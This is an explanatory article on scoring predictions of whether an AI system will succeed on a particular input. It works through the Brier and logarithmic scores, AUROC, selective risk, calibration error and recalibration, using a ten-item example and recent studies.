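# How to Score Predictions of Whether an AI System Will Succeed on a Given Input

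## What a success predictor is and what there is to score

A success predictor estimates how likely an AI system is to handle a particular input correctly. It might give a language model a 0.85 chance of solving a certain maths problem and a 0.2 chance of repairing a certain piece of software. Benchmark accuracy is an average over many inputs, so a user can't tell from an accuracy of 90 per cent whether their own input is among the 10 per cent that the system gets wrong. A usable estimate for that input helps them decide whether to let the system go ahead, send the input to a different system, or do the work themselves.

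Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, routed maths problems among several language models according to each model's predicted chance of success. On the MATH benchmark, this matched the best single model at up to 70 per cent less cost. Routing can tolerate a fair number of wrong predictions, since each one usually wastes a little money or leads to a somewhat worse answer. Other users want a predictor so they can hold back inputs on which a failure would do serious harm, and there a handful of wrong predictions may be too many. Much of the difficulty in scoring predictors comes from this difference in how much error users can tolerate.

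### System, input, outcome, predictor

The *system* is the AI model or agent whose success is being predicted, in a fixed configuration. The definition includes the configuration because changing the settings can change the results. Lugoloobi and colleagues ran the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B on the same maths problems at three levels of reasoning effort, taking the majority answer of five attempts each time. Its success rate was 86.6 per cent at the low setting and 92.0 per cent at the high one. For prediction, the model at each of these settings is a separate system, and a predictor built for one may do badly on the other.

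An *input* is whatever the system receives, such as a question, a prompt, or a task with files and tools attached. The *outcome* is the recorded grade of one attempt at it, 1 for success and 0 for failure.

Most language models draw their outputs partly at random, so the same system can pass an input on one attempt and fail it on another. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes an agent that solved one software task from the Django project in nine attempts out of ten and another in one attempt out of ten. For the easier task, 0.9 is an excellent prediction, and a single failure does not refute that prediction because about one attempt in ten will fail. Scoring compares predicted probabilities with outcomes recorded as 0 for failure or 1 for success, and it needs many outcomes to be informative.

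Let x be an input, y its outcome and p(x) the number that the predictor assigns. The aim is for p(x) to be close to P(y = 1 | x), the probability of success given what the predictor can observe about the input. Two predictors that observe different things can therefore give the same input different probabilities and both be correct. For example, a predictor that sees only a question's subject might correctly give a chemistry question 0.7, while a more useful one that sees the full text correctly gives it 0.95.

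Predictors can be built in several ways. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned a language model with 8 billion parameters on records of which questions eight models had got right and wrong. Lugoloobi and colleagues used probes, small linear models whose inputs are the system's internal activations after it has processed the prompt and before it has produced any output. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks.

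Xiao and colleagues' main predictor uses the system's finished answer as well as the question, so the system has to run before the predictor can. A probe needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack. These differences don't change how the predictions are scored. As Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, the standard metrics need two things per example, a confidence score and a judgement of correctness. The scorer therefore doesn't need to know how the predictor works.

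### From rain forecasts to AI test results

Meteorologists had to score probability forecasts long before language models existed. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) worried that forecasters who know how they will be graded may forecast something other than what they expect to get a better score. He proposed a score, now known as the Brier score, meant to remove that temptation. In one of his examples, it rains on three of ten occasions. Brier observed that a forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would get the best score by forecasting a 0.3 probability of rain every time.

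He also saw that a close match between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies does not show how useful the forecasts are, because a forecast near 0 or 1 usually helps more than one in the middle. In his own data, a series of 85 forecasts, rain followed 7 per cent of those below 0.20 and 50 per cent of those at 0.80 or above. The forecaster could evidently tell wetter occasions from drier ones, but his high probabilities were far above the observed frequency.

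The idea of rejecting inputs arose separately, in machines that read cheques. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, analysed a device for recognising numerals printed in magnetic ink, which could either identify a character or reject it and leave the document for special handling. He assumed that a misreading is worse than a rejection and a rejection worse than a correct reading, and worked out which rule gives the fewest errors for any chosen rejection rate. The rule, as he stated it in 1970, is to accept the most probable character if its probability reaches a certain level, and otherwise to reject. Chow noted that some rejected characters would have been read correctly, so the number of errors avoided is usually smaller than the number of rejections. His 1957 and 1970 papers are both in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), edited by Ashok Agrawala.

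In Chow's machine, the recogniser was also the predictor. Hernández-Orallo, Schellaert and Martínez-Plumed (2022), in *Training on the Test Set*, proposed using a separate model, called an assessor, to predict success. Developers already test AI systems on large numbers of problems, but then reduce the results to a few averages. An assessor learns from the individual results to estimate the probability of each possible result, given a description of the system and the problem. They proposed that every deployed AI system should come with an assessor.

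### Ten predictions and a threshold

Ten invented inputs, in order from the highest prediction to the lowest, are enough to show how the main quantities work.

| Item | Predicted probability of success | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 |

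Six of the ten attempts succeeded, so the *base rate* is 0.6. The surprises are item 3, where the system failed despite a prediction of 0.85, and item 9, where it succeeded despite a prediction of 0.30.

To act on such scores, a user picks a *threshold*, accepts every input whose score is at or above it, and rejects the rest. *Coverage* is the share of inputs accepted. *Selective risk* is the share of accepted inputs on which the system fails, and it is undefined if the user accepts nothing. In *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) define both quantities for the whole population of inputs, with coverage as the probability of acceptance and selective risk as the expected loss on accepted inputs. The values calculated from a table of results are estimates of these population values.

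At a threshold of 0.80, items 1 to 4 are accepted and one of them is a failure, so coverage is 0.4 and selective risk is 1/4. Lowering the threshold to 0.60 raises coverage to 0.6 and reduces selective risk to 1/6, because the two extra items both succeeded. With a good predictor and plenty of data, a less cautious threshold should not produce a lower error rate, but with ten items a single failure ranked too high is enough to cause this.

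Users often start instead with an *error tolerance*, the highest selective risk they will allow. If the tolerance is 0.20, the largest acceptable set in the table is items 1 to 6, and coverage is 0.6. If the tolerance is zero, only items 1 and 2 qualify, and coverage drops to 0.2. Coverage at fixed risk depends on the system as well as the predictor. A model that always fails is perfectly predictable (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025, *PredictaBoard*), but its coverage is 0 at any tolerance below 1.

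### Three questions

A success predictor can be scored on calibration (whether its probabilities are right), discrimination (whether it ranks successes above failures) and selective risk (how many errors get through when the user rejects low scores). It can do well on one of these and badly on another.

*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed success rates. Among inputs with a prediction of 0.8, about 80 per cent should succeed. Ten items are too few to check this at each predicted probability, but the average prediction in the table, 0.61, is close to the base rate of 0.6. This is weak evidence of calibration, since predictions that are too high for some inputs and too low for others can cancel out.

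*Discrimination* is a predictor's ability to give successes higher scores than failures. The usual measure of it, the AUROC, is the proportion of pairs of one success and one failure in which the success has the higher score. The table has six successes and four failures, which makes 24 such pairs. The success has the higher score in 18 of them, so the AUROC is 18/24, or 0.75.

A predictor that assigns 0.6 to every item in the table is like Brier's forecaster who gives a 0.3 probability of rain every day. It is perfectly calibrated on these data, because six of the ten items succeed, but it gives no reason to prefer one item to another. A threshold of 0.6 or less accepts all ten items, with a selective risk of 0.4, and a higher threshold accepts none. Accepting a random half of the items would still give an expected error rate of 0.4. A user with a tolerance of 0.20 could accept six items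 with the original predictor but can accept none with this one.

Dividing all ten original predictions by two produces the opposite failure. The order of the items doesn't change, so 18 of the 24 pairs are still in the right order, and a user who also halves the threshold accepts the same items with the same errors. But the average prediction is now 0.305 for a system that succeeds six times in ten. A user who took the predictions at face value and accepted only inputs with at least an even chance of success would reject everything, since the highest prediction is 0.475.

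Franc and colleagues proved the general point behind this example. A score that ranks inputs by their true risk is enough to build the best accept-or-reject rule, even if its numerical values mean nothing. This holds whether the user wants the lowest total loss, the most coverage within a risk limit or the least risk at a set coverage. The user still has to find the right threshold, which is manageable with graded examples. Without them, the user has only the probabilities to go by, so those need to be right.

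Discrimination and selective risk are harder to tell apart because both depend on the order of the scores, but two predictors can match on one and differ on the other. A second predictor might rank the same ten inputs so that their outcomes, from highest score to lowest, are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0. It also gets 18 of the 24 pairs right, so its AUROC is identical. A user who can tolerate no errors does better with it, accepting four items before the first failure instead of two. A user with a tolerance of 0.20 does slightly worse, accepting five items instead of six. The AUROC counts a misordered pair the same wherever it falls in the list, while a user with a strict tolerance cares mostly about the top.

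Real predictors can also rank inputs better than chance while misstating the probability of success. Every language model that Barkan and colleagues tested overestimated its success rate on the Python tasks, yet most ranked the tasks better than chance. Xiao and colleagues compared several ways of predicting whether Llama3.1-8B had answered a general-knowledge question correctly. One was to show a larger model similar past cases and ask for a percentage; another was to fine-tune a model on Llama's record. Their AUROCs were almost the same, 0.862 and 0.857, but the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy was 0.103 for the prompted model and 0.017 for the fine-tuned one.

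How much such a gap matters depends on how people, or the models themselves, use the numbers. Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine coding contracts, paying a dollar for a success and charging a dollar for a failure. They chose tasks so that the model could solve about half, which meant that accepting every contract would earn nothing on average. Claude Sonnet 3.5 came to decline about half of the offers, and its profits rose, although it became no better at telling which tasks it could do. GPT 4.1 got slightly better at ranking the tasks but kept accepting nearly as many as before, and made roughly nothing. For these two models, both since superseded, the number of offers accepted affected profits more than the small change in ranking did.

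*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration, discrimination and the Brier score for AI agents, and uses only the Brier score to represent predictability in its overall index. This is a reasonable summary, because the Brier score depends on both calibration and discrimination. But a poor score can come from either, and they need different fixes. If an agent's confidence is merely too high, a correction fitted to a modest number of graded examples may be enough; Xiao and colleagues adapted a predictor to a new dataset using 5 per cent of its data. If the confidence is no higher on successes than on failures, rescaling cannot help, and the predictor needs better information about the inputs.

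## The Brier score and other proper scoring rules

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. For n attempts, with predictions pᵢ and outcomes yᵢ of 1 or 0,

BS = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. Perfect predictions score 0, and predictions that are certain and wrong every time score 1.

In the ten-item table, item 1 succeeded after a prediction of 0.95, so its squared error is 0.05², or 0.0025. Item 3 failed after a prediction of 0.85, which gives 0.7225. Item 9 succeeded after a prediction of 0.30, which gives 0.49. The ten squared errors add up to 1.935, so their mean, the Brier score, is 0.1935. Items 3 and 9 account for over 60 per cent of it.

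That number is hard to interpret without a baseline. Predicting 0.5 for every item scores 0.25 whatever the outcomes. Predicting the base rate of 0.6 for every item scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, the lowest score any constant prediction can get on these data. The *Brier skill score* is the proportional improvement over predicting the base rate, here 1 − 0.1935/0.24, or about 0.19. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predicting the base rate, and negative for anything worse.

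Older Brier scores may be twice as large as modern ones, because Brier added the squared errors for both rain and no rain. His ten forecasts scored 0.19, while a constant forecast of 0.3 scored 0.42. On today's scale, those scores would be 0.095 and 0.21.

The choice of comparison matters in recent work too. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026) describes a predictor of AI systems' answers on hidden benchmarks. Before it has seen any graded answers, it predicts one half for every question by default, which scores 0.250. Starting from a language model's estimate instead lowered the score to 0.199 over 39 cases (90 per cent interval 0.166 to 0.227). But these runs left out the language model's ratings of individual questions, so much of the gain may have come from better guesses at overall accuracy. Someone who knew only that a system succeeds 72 per cent of the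 time could score 0.20 by predicting 0.72 for every question.

### Why the true probability scores best

Suppose an input's true probability of success is q and the predictor reports p. The expected squared error is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the first is the squared distance between p and q, which is zero only when they are equal. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one, as with the Brier score.

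A small change to the formula can remove this property. Suppose the score were the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, without the squaring. For an input with a 0.7 chance of success, reporting 0.7 would give an expected score of 0.42, while reporting 1 would give 0.30, which is better because lower scores are better. Jolliffe and Stephenson (2008), in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, show that this linear score favours moving the forecast to 0 or 1 except when the true probability is one half. A developer who used it to choose between predictors would tend to pick an overconfident one.

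### Confident mistakes and the logarithmic score

The main alternative is the *logarithmic score*, which Gneiting and Raftery trace to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good. It is the average of −ln(p) for successes and −ln(1 − p) for failures, with the sign chosen so that lower is better. It is also strictly proper, because the expected score is q(−ln p) + (1 − q)(−ln(1 − p)), and its derivative with respect to p is zero only at p = q.

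The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. A single item can add at most 1 to the sum of squared errors, but it can add an unlimited amount to the logarithmic score. The table below shows how the scores in the ten-item example change as the prediction for item 3, which the system failed, rises.

| Predictions | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with 0.85 for item 3 | 0.194 | 0.566 |
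| 0.99 for item 3 | 0.219 | 0.837 |
| 1.00 for item 3 | 0.221 | infinite |
| Base rate of 0.6 for every item | 0.240 | 0.673 |

If the predictor gives 0.99 for item 3, it still beats the base rate on the Brier score but does much worse than the base rate on the logarithmic score. If it gives 1.00, its logarithmic score is infinite, however good its predictions on other items are.

Language models do give such answers. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) tested several models on forecasting whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. DeepSeek answered exactly 0 or 100 per cent for 85 per cent of the trials. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.193 from always predicting the base rate. The other 15 per cent of trials could have added at most 0.15 to that score, so some of the certain answers must have been wrong, which would make its logarithmic score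 infinite. Evaluators usually avoid infinite scores by capping predictions, for instance at 0.001 and 0.999, but then the choice of cap affects the result. A certain answer that turns out wrong scores 6.9 with that cap and 9.2 with a cap of 0.0001 and 0.9999.

The Brier score penalises overconfidence too mildly for safety-critical uses. Suppose a system fails on one input in a hundred and a predictor puts the chance of failure at one in a thousand. This error raises the expected Brier score by less than 1 per cent, from 0.0099 to just under 0.0100, but raises the expected logarithmic score by 25 per cent, from 0.056 to 0.070. The difference between a 0.99 and a 0.999 chance of success probably doesn't matter to a router choosing between cheap and expensive models, but it does matter to someone deciding whether to let an agent alter a hospital's records. With the logarithmic score, however,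 one wrongly graded item with an extreme prediction can determine which predictor scores better.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained language models to forecast real-world events, using five different proper scoring rules as the reward. The model trained on the Brier score had the best Brier score and the highest AUROC, while the model trained on the logarithmic score had the best logarithmic score and the lowest calibration error. The differences in overall accuracy and discrimination were fairly small. All proper scoring rules have the same optimal prediction, but they penalize deviations from it differently, which matters in training because the model's predictions are never all optimal.

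### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

In 1973 the meteorologist A. H. Murphy published a way to split the Brier score into three parts. It starts by grouping the predictions into bins. If bin k has nₖ items, an average prediction of p̄ₖ and a success rate of ȳₖ, and the overall base rate is ȳ, then

BS = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- Reliability = (1/n) Σ nₖ(p̄ₖ − ȳₖ)²
- Resolution = (1/n) Σ nₖ(ȳₖ − ȳ)²
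- Uncertainty = ȳ(1 − ȳ)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower values are better despite the name. Resolution is high when the success rate differs a lot from bin to bin, which means the predictions separate easier inputs from harder ones. Uncertainty is the score for always predicting the base rate, and it does not depend on the predictor.

With the ten items in two bins of five, the calculation is short.

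| Bin | Average prediction | Success rate | Squared gap between them | Squared gap from base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1 to 5 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.0016 | 0.04 |
| Items 6 to 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.0004 | 0.04 |

Averaging over the bins gives a reliability of 0.001 and a resolution of 0.04, and the uncertainty is 0.24. The predictor is close to calibrated when measured with bins this coarse, and nearly all of its advantage over always predicting the base rate comes from resolution.

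These parts add up to 0.201, but the Brier score is 0.1935. The equation is exact only if all the predictions in a bin are identical. Here it gives the score the predictor would get if it replaced its first five predictions with 0.84 and its last five with 0.38. That discards the differences within each bin, some of which were informative. In the second bin, for example, item 6 had the highest prediction and succeeded, while item 10 had the lowest and failed.

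Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, derived the missing terms. One is the variance of the predictions within bins, which adds 0.0185 in this example. The other is twice the covariance between predictions and outcomes within bins, which subtracts 0.026. Together they subtract 0.0075, which is the gap between 0.201 and 0.1935. They recommend counting both terms as part of resolution, which makes resolution 0.0475 here. In their example of 4,928 sea temperature forecasts, the three-part sum overstated the Brier score by up to 25 per cent when there were few bins.

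If each of the ten items has its own bin, the extra terms vanish, but every bin's success rate is either 0 or 1. Reliability becomes 0.1935 and resolution 0.24, as if the predictor separated successes from failures perfectly and only needed recalibrating. This is an extreme case of a bias described in a more general form. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* shows that, on a finite sample, the decomposition overstates how much recalibration could improve the score. Expected calibration error also relies on bins and is sensitive to how many are used.

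With sensible bins, the decomposition shows how much recalibration could improve a poor score. In principle, recalibration can eliminate the reliability term, as the meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain, but it cannot improve the resolution. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) used the decomposition to compare ways of asking a language model how it had done. They had 12 models attempt 38 tasks and then rate each attempt from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including the effort required. Averaged across models, effort (reversed, so that low effort predicted success) had the lowest calibration error and the highest resolution. Confidence had reasonable resolution but was much less well calibrated. Ratings of how pleasant the task was also had low calibration error, but only because they stayed close to the average.

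### Comparing systems of different accuracy

Raw Brier scores are not comparable between systems because uncertainty depends on the base rate. Predictions for a system that always fails can get a perfect Brier score of 0, so, as Pacchiardi and colleagues point out, a ranking based only on the quality of predictions would put that system first. The problem also affects useful systems. Always predicting the base rate scores 0.24 for a system that succeeds 60 per cent of the time and 0.0475 for one that succeeds 95 per cent of the time, though it doesn't distinguish between inputs in either case.

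The predictability component of Rabanser and colleagues' reliability index is 1 minus the raw Brier score, with no correction for the base rate, although they describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. An agent that states its own average success rate before every task would get 0.75 for predictability if it succeeded half the time and 0.91 if it succeeded nine times in ten. A rise in this component from one model to the next could therefore come entirely from higher accuracy.

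The Brier skill score removes this effect by dividing by the base-rate score. It is undefined for a system that always succeeds or always fails, because the base-rate score is then zero. It is also not strictly a proper score if the base rate comes from the same outcomes as the predictions being scored. The outcomes then affect both the numerator and the denominator, and a predictor can gain slightly by misreporting its probabilities. Gneiting and Raftery, citing Murphy, note that this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. With a small test set, taking the base rate from separate data avoids the problem.

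A negative skill score also doesn't prove that a predictor has no information. Always predicting 0.5 for the 95 per cent system has a skill of about −4.3, while always predicting 0.95 has a skill of 0, though neither distinguishes one input from another. Jolliffe and Stephenson proved that no proper score that is an average over separate predictions can give every constant prediction the same expected value. They would rather give up equal expected scores for constant predictions than properness.

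Robert Winkler, a decision theorist, proposed a different rescaling in 1994, which Pacchiardi and colleagues use in their benchmark. For each input, it subtracts the prediction's squared error from that of the base rate c, then divides the difference by (1 − c)² if the prediction is above c and by c² otherwise. These divisors are the largest possible improvements in each direction, so a certain and correct prediction of either success or failure scores 1. Always predicting the base rate gives an average of 0. The average for the ten items is 0.176, a little below the Brier skill score.

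The difference between the two is larger for very accurate systems. If c is 0.95, a correct prediction of certain failure improves on the base rate's squared error by 0.9025, while a correct prediction of certain success improves on it by only 0.0025. Winkler's score gives them equal credit, but it penalizes some mistakes very heavily. A failure after a prediction of 0.99 scores about −31, enough to cancel about 32 successes at the same prediction. A stable estimate for a highly accurate system therefore needs a lot of data.

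Simple predictors have not done well on this measure. Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 12 predictors for each of 41 language models, using only the text of the question. The best pairs of model and predictor reached about 0.15 on questions from the same benchmark as the training data, and most were close to 0. For the less accurate language models, no predictor scored above 0, and the predictors that used the most detailed description of the question often did worst, apparently because they had overfitted.

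Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different sets of cases mix the forecaster's skill with how predictable the cases are. Even after a perfect correction for the base rate, a higher skill score for system A than for system B may mean that A has a better predictor or that A's failures are easier to predict. Someone choosing a system and predictor together may not care which, but a researcher comparing prediction methods should test them on the same attempts by the same system.

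### The Brier score as the main metric

The best argument for reporting a proper score first is that developers will optimise whatever number comes first. If the score is proper, they cannot expect to improve it by making the predictor report something other than its best estimate. By contrast, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that a predictor can push expected calibration error towards zero by giving the system's overall accuracy for every input. That predictor has a Brier skill score of zero, so it gains nothing on that measure. A proper score only removes the incentive to misreport predictions, however. A developer who can also choose the system can still improve the raw Brier score by picking one that nearly always fails.

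The main objection is that a single number mixes calibration with ranking, and some users need only the ranking. Halving all ten predictions in the table raises the Brier score to 0.286 and lowers the skill score from 0.19 to −0.19. The halved predictions therefore score worse than predicting 0.6 for every item, even though their ranking is unchanged. DeepSeek's forecasts of cancer trials show the same problem in practice. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* reports that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve from stated to actual probabilities, lowered their Brier score from 0.223 to 0.148, comfortably better than always predicting the base rate. It makes sense to report the score both before and after such a correction, fitted on separate data, because some users will take the probabilities as given and others can recalibrate them.

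A Brier score also requires probabilities, but many predictors produce other kinds of scores. An effort rating of 7 out of 10, for example, is not a probability of 0.7. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to standardise their ratings and treat the results as probabilities, so their calibration results partly reflect that conversion. Their AUROC results are unaffected because they use the raw ratings.

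Two recent papers on agents report the Brier score alongside separate measures of calibration and ranking. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) evaluates agents' predictions of their own success, and uses expected calibration error and AUROC as the separate measures. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) predicts success from the record of an agent's steps.

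## Calibration

A success predictor is perfectly calibrated if, among all the inputs to which it gives a probability s, a proportion s succeed. In symbols,

P(y = 1 | p(x) = s) = s

for every value s that it gives. The condition applies to groups of inputs with the same prediction. It does not require p(x) to be a good estimate for any particular input in the group.

The *calibration error* is the average distance between a prediction and the success rate of the inputs that share it:

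CE = E |p(x) − P(y = 1 | p(x))|

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody observes the success rate in this formula, so evaluators have to estimate it. If a predictor gives 2,000 inputs 2,000 different probabilities, each probability has only one outcome, a 0 or a 1, so evaluators usually group similar predictions.

### Calibration curves

To draw a calibration curve, or reliability diagram, an evaluator divides the predictions into bins and plots each bin's success rate against its average prediction. If the predictions are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points fall below the diagonal when a bin's predictions were too high and above it when they were too low. With two bins of five, the ten-item example has one point at (0.84, 0.80), just below the diagonal, and one at (0.38, 0.40), just above it. A good diagram also shows how many items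 each point represents, because a point far from the diagonal may be based on only a few attempts.

Researchers use "overconfident" in two ways. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense use it for predictions that are higher than the observed success rate, while Berta and colleagues use it for predictions that are too close to 0 or 1. A prediction of 0.1 for inputs that succeed 30 per cent of the time is overconfident only in the second sense. The first sense is more useful for success predictors, since a probability that is too high leads users to accept inputs they should reject.

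### Expected calibration error

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between prediction and success rate, with each bin weighted by its number of items:

ECE = Σ (nₖ/n) |ȳₖ − p̄ₖ|

ECE is calculated like Murphy's reliability term, but with absolute gaps instead of squared ones. With two equal-count bins, the gaps in the ten-item example are 0.04 and 0.02, so ECE is 0.03. Five equal-width bins give a very different result.

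| Bin | Items | Average prediction | Success rate | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 4 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 2 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 1 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

ECE is now 0.29, almost ten times as high, for the same predictions and outcomes. ECE also depends on which bin includes a boundary value. Each bin in the table includes its left edge, as in *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022), so predictions of exactly 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40 go into the upper bin. Moving those three to the lower bin changes ECE to 0.17. One bin for all ten items gives 0.01, and a separate bin for each gives 0.36.

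Merging two bins never raises ECE, and it lowers ECE when their gaps are in opposite directions, because those gaps partly cancel. Coarse bins can therefore hide real miscalibration. With fine bins, chance variation adds to the measured error.

The equal-count variant, also known as adaptive calibration error, puts the same number of items in each bin, which avoids bins with only one or two. It works less well when many predictions are identical, as they often are when language models state their own confidence. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that each used only 15 to 28 different numbers. With a large enough test set, an evaluator can give each of those numbers its own bin.

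### Small samples and alternatives to binning

Suppose a predictor correctly gives 0.8 to every input in a bin. By chance, the success rate will differ from 0.8 by an average of about 0.10 with ten inputs, 0.03 with 100, and 0.01 with 1,000. ECE counts differences in both directions as error, so even a perfectly calibrated predictor gets an ECE above zero.

An evaluator can estimate the ECE to expect from chance alone by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the predicted probabilities and recalculating the ECE each time. If the ten predictions in the example were perfectly calibrated, their ECE with the five equal-width bins would average 0.23. The observed 0.29 is therefore very weak evidence of miscalibration.

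*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) compares binning methods on image classifiers and finds that equal-count bins generally give less biased estimates than equal-width bins. The number of bins that minimizes bias depends on the sample size.

Some alternatives replace bins with kernels, which average over nearby predictions and give closer ones more weight. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that users must then choose a bandwidth, which is how far the averaging reaches, instead of choosing bins. Smooth ECE sets the bandwidth automatically. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), some kernel methods are slow on large datasets because their running time grows with the square of the number of items.

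Berta and colleagues' estimator, V-ECE, trains a model on part of the data to classify predictions as too high or too low, then tests it on the rest. It scores each held-out item y − p if the model classified the prediction as too low and p − y if too high, then averages the scores. Wrong classifications lower the average, so the expected estimate cannot exceed the true calibration error.

They tested 17 estimators on predictions from real classifiers, simulating the outcomes so that they knew the true error. Most methods that fitted bins or curves to the same outcomes they scored overestimated the error in 69 to 98 per cent of trials, compared with 13 to 34 per cent for versions of V-ECE. But plain ECE with 15 equal-count bins was about as accurate as the default V-ECE. The test sets had between 915 and 10,177 items, and at that size plain ECE seems good enough for estimating an average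 gap, provided the evaluator remembers that its estimates tend to be too high.

### Good calibration, poor predictions

The constant predictor that gives 0.6 to all ten items has an ECE of zero, and a better estimator of calibration error would not change that. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) notes that constant predictions of this kind also count as well calibrated under smooth ECE.

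A predictor can also be calibrated overall but miscalibrated on each group of inputs. Suppose half of a system's inputs are chemistry questions, on which it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and half are law questions, on which it succeeds 50 per cent of the time. A predictor that gives 0.7 to all of them is perfectly calibrated overall, but its predictions are 0.2 too low for chemistry and 0.2 too high for law. A law firm relying on the predictor would expect 30 per cent of answers to fail, but 50 per cent would.

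*Multicalibration* is a stricter standard that requires calibration within each of many groups, which may overlap and need not be known in advance. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes a version for language models in which the model labels examples with yes-or-no attributes that define the groups. But each extra division leaves fewer items per group, which worsens the small-sample bias. A developer who knows where the predictor will be used can instead check properly the few groups that matter for that use.

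### How well calibrated are current predictors?

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Independent measurements from 2026 mostly show overconfidence.

Dai and Wang tested stated confidence on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. ECE ranged from 0.08 for GPT-5.2 to 0.17 for a small Qwen model. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.15, nearly all of it from answers given with a confidence of 100. These made up 68 per cent of its answers, and only 79 per cent of them were correct. A cautious user cannot filter out the errors among them by raising the threshold, because 100 is already the maximum.

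*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari et al., 2026) compares stated confidence with a probe on a model trained to forecast world events. Over 3,020 attempts, the two ranked answers about equally well (AUROC 0.758 and 0.756), but expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for the probe. Stated confidence was nearly calibrated below 0.5 and much too high above it. Answers with a stated probability of 0.93 were right 70 per cent of the time, and those at 0.75 only 44 per cent. The difference was larger for GLM-4.7-Flash, a general-purpose model, with an ECE of 0.287 for stated confidence and 0.054 for the probe.

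A third way to get a confidence score is to sample several answers and measure how much they agree in meaning. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) did this for Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on four question-answering datasets. Average ECE was between 0.17 and 0.26. It stayed about the same when the models were trained only to answer correctly, but fell to between 0.11 and 0.13 when training also rewarded agreement among correct answers and disagreement among wrong ones.

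Stated confidence may be unreliable partly because models favour their own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models are consistently more confident in their own answers than in answers from the user. In one cluster of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user gave the answer and as high as 60 per cent when the model did.

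### Recalibration

The simplest common way to recalibrate predictions is *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of every prediction by a positive number T:

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = (1/T) ln(p/(1 − p))

Values of T above 1 move predictions towards 0.5, and values below 1 move them away from it. If T is 2, a prediction of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and one of 0.30 becomes 0.40. The method needs few examples because it fits only one number.

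But temperature scaling can't move a prediction across 0.5. It could lower the forecasting model's 0.93 to 0.70, but not its 0.75 to 0.44. It also can't repair the halved predictions from the ten-item example, which are all below 0.5. Platt scaling can handle these cases because it also adds a constant to the log-odds, which shifts all the predictions up or down.

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher prediction should never get a lower corrected value. It sorts the outcomes by prediction, and wherever a group of items has a higher success rate than the group with the next-higher predictions, it merges the two and gives them their joint success rate. For the ten items, this produces four different corrected values.

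| Items | Original predictions | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.95, 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 3 to 6 | 0.85 to 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 7 to 9 | 0.50 to 0.30 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

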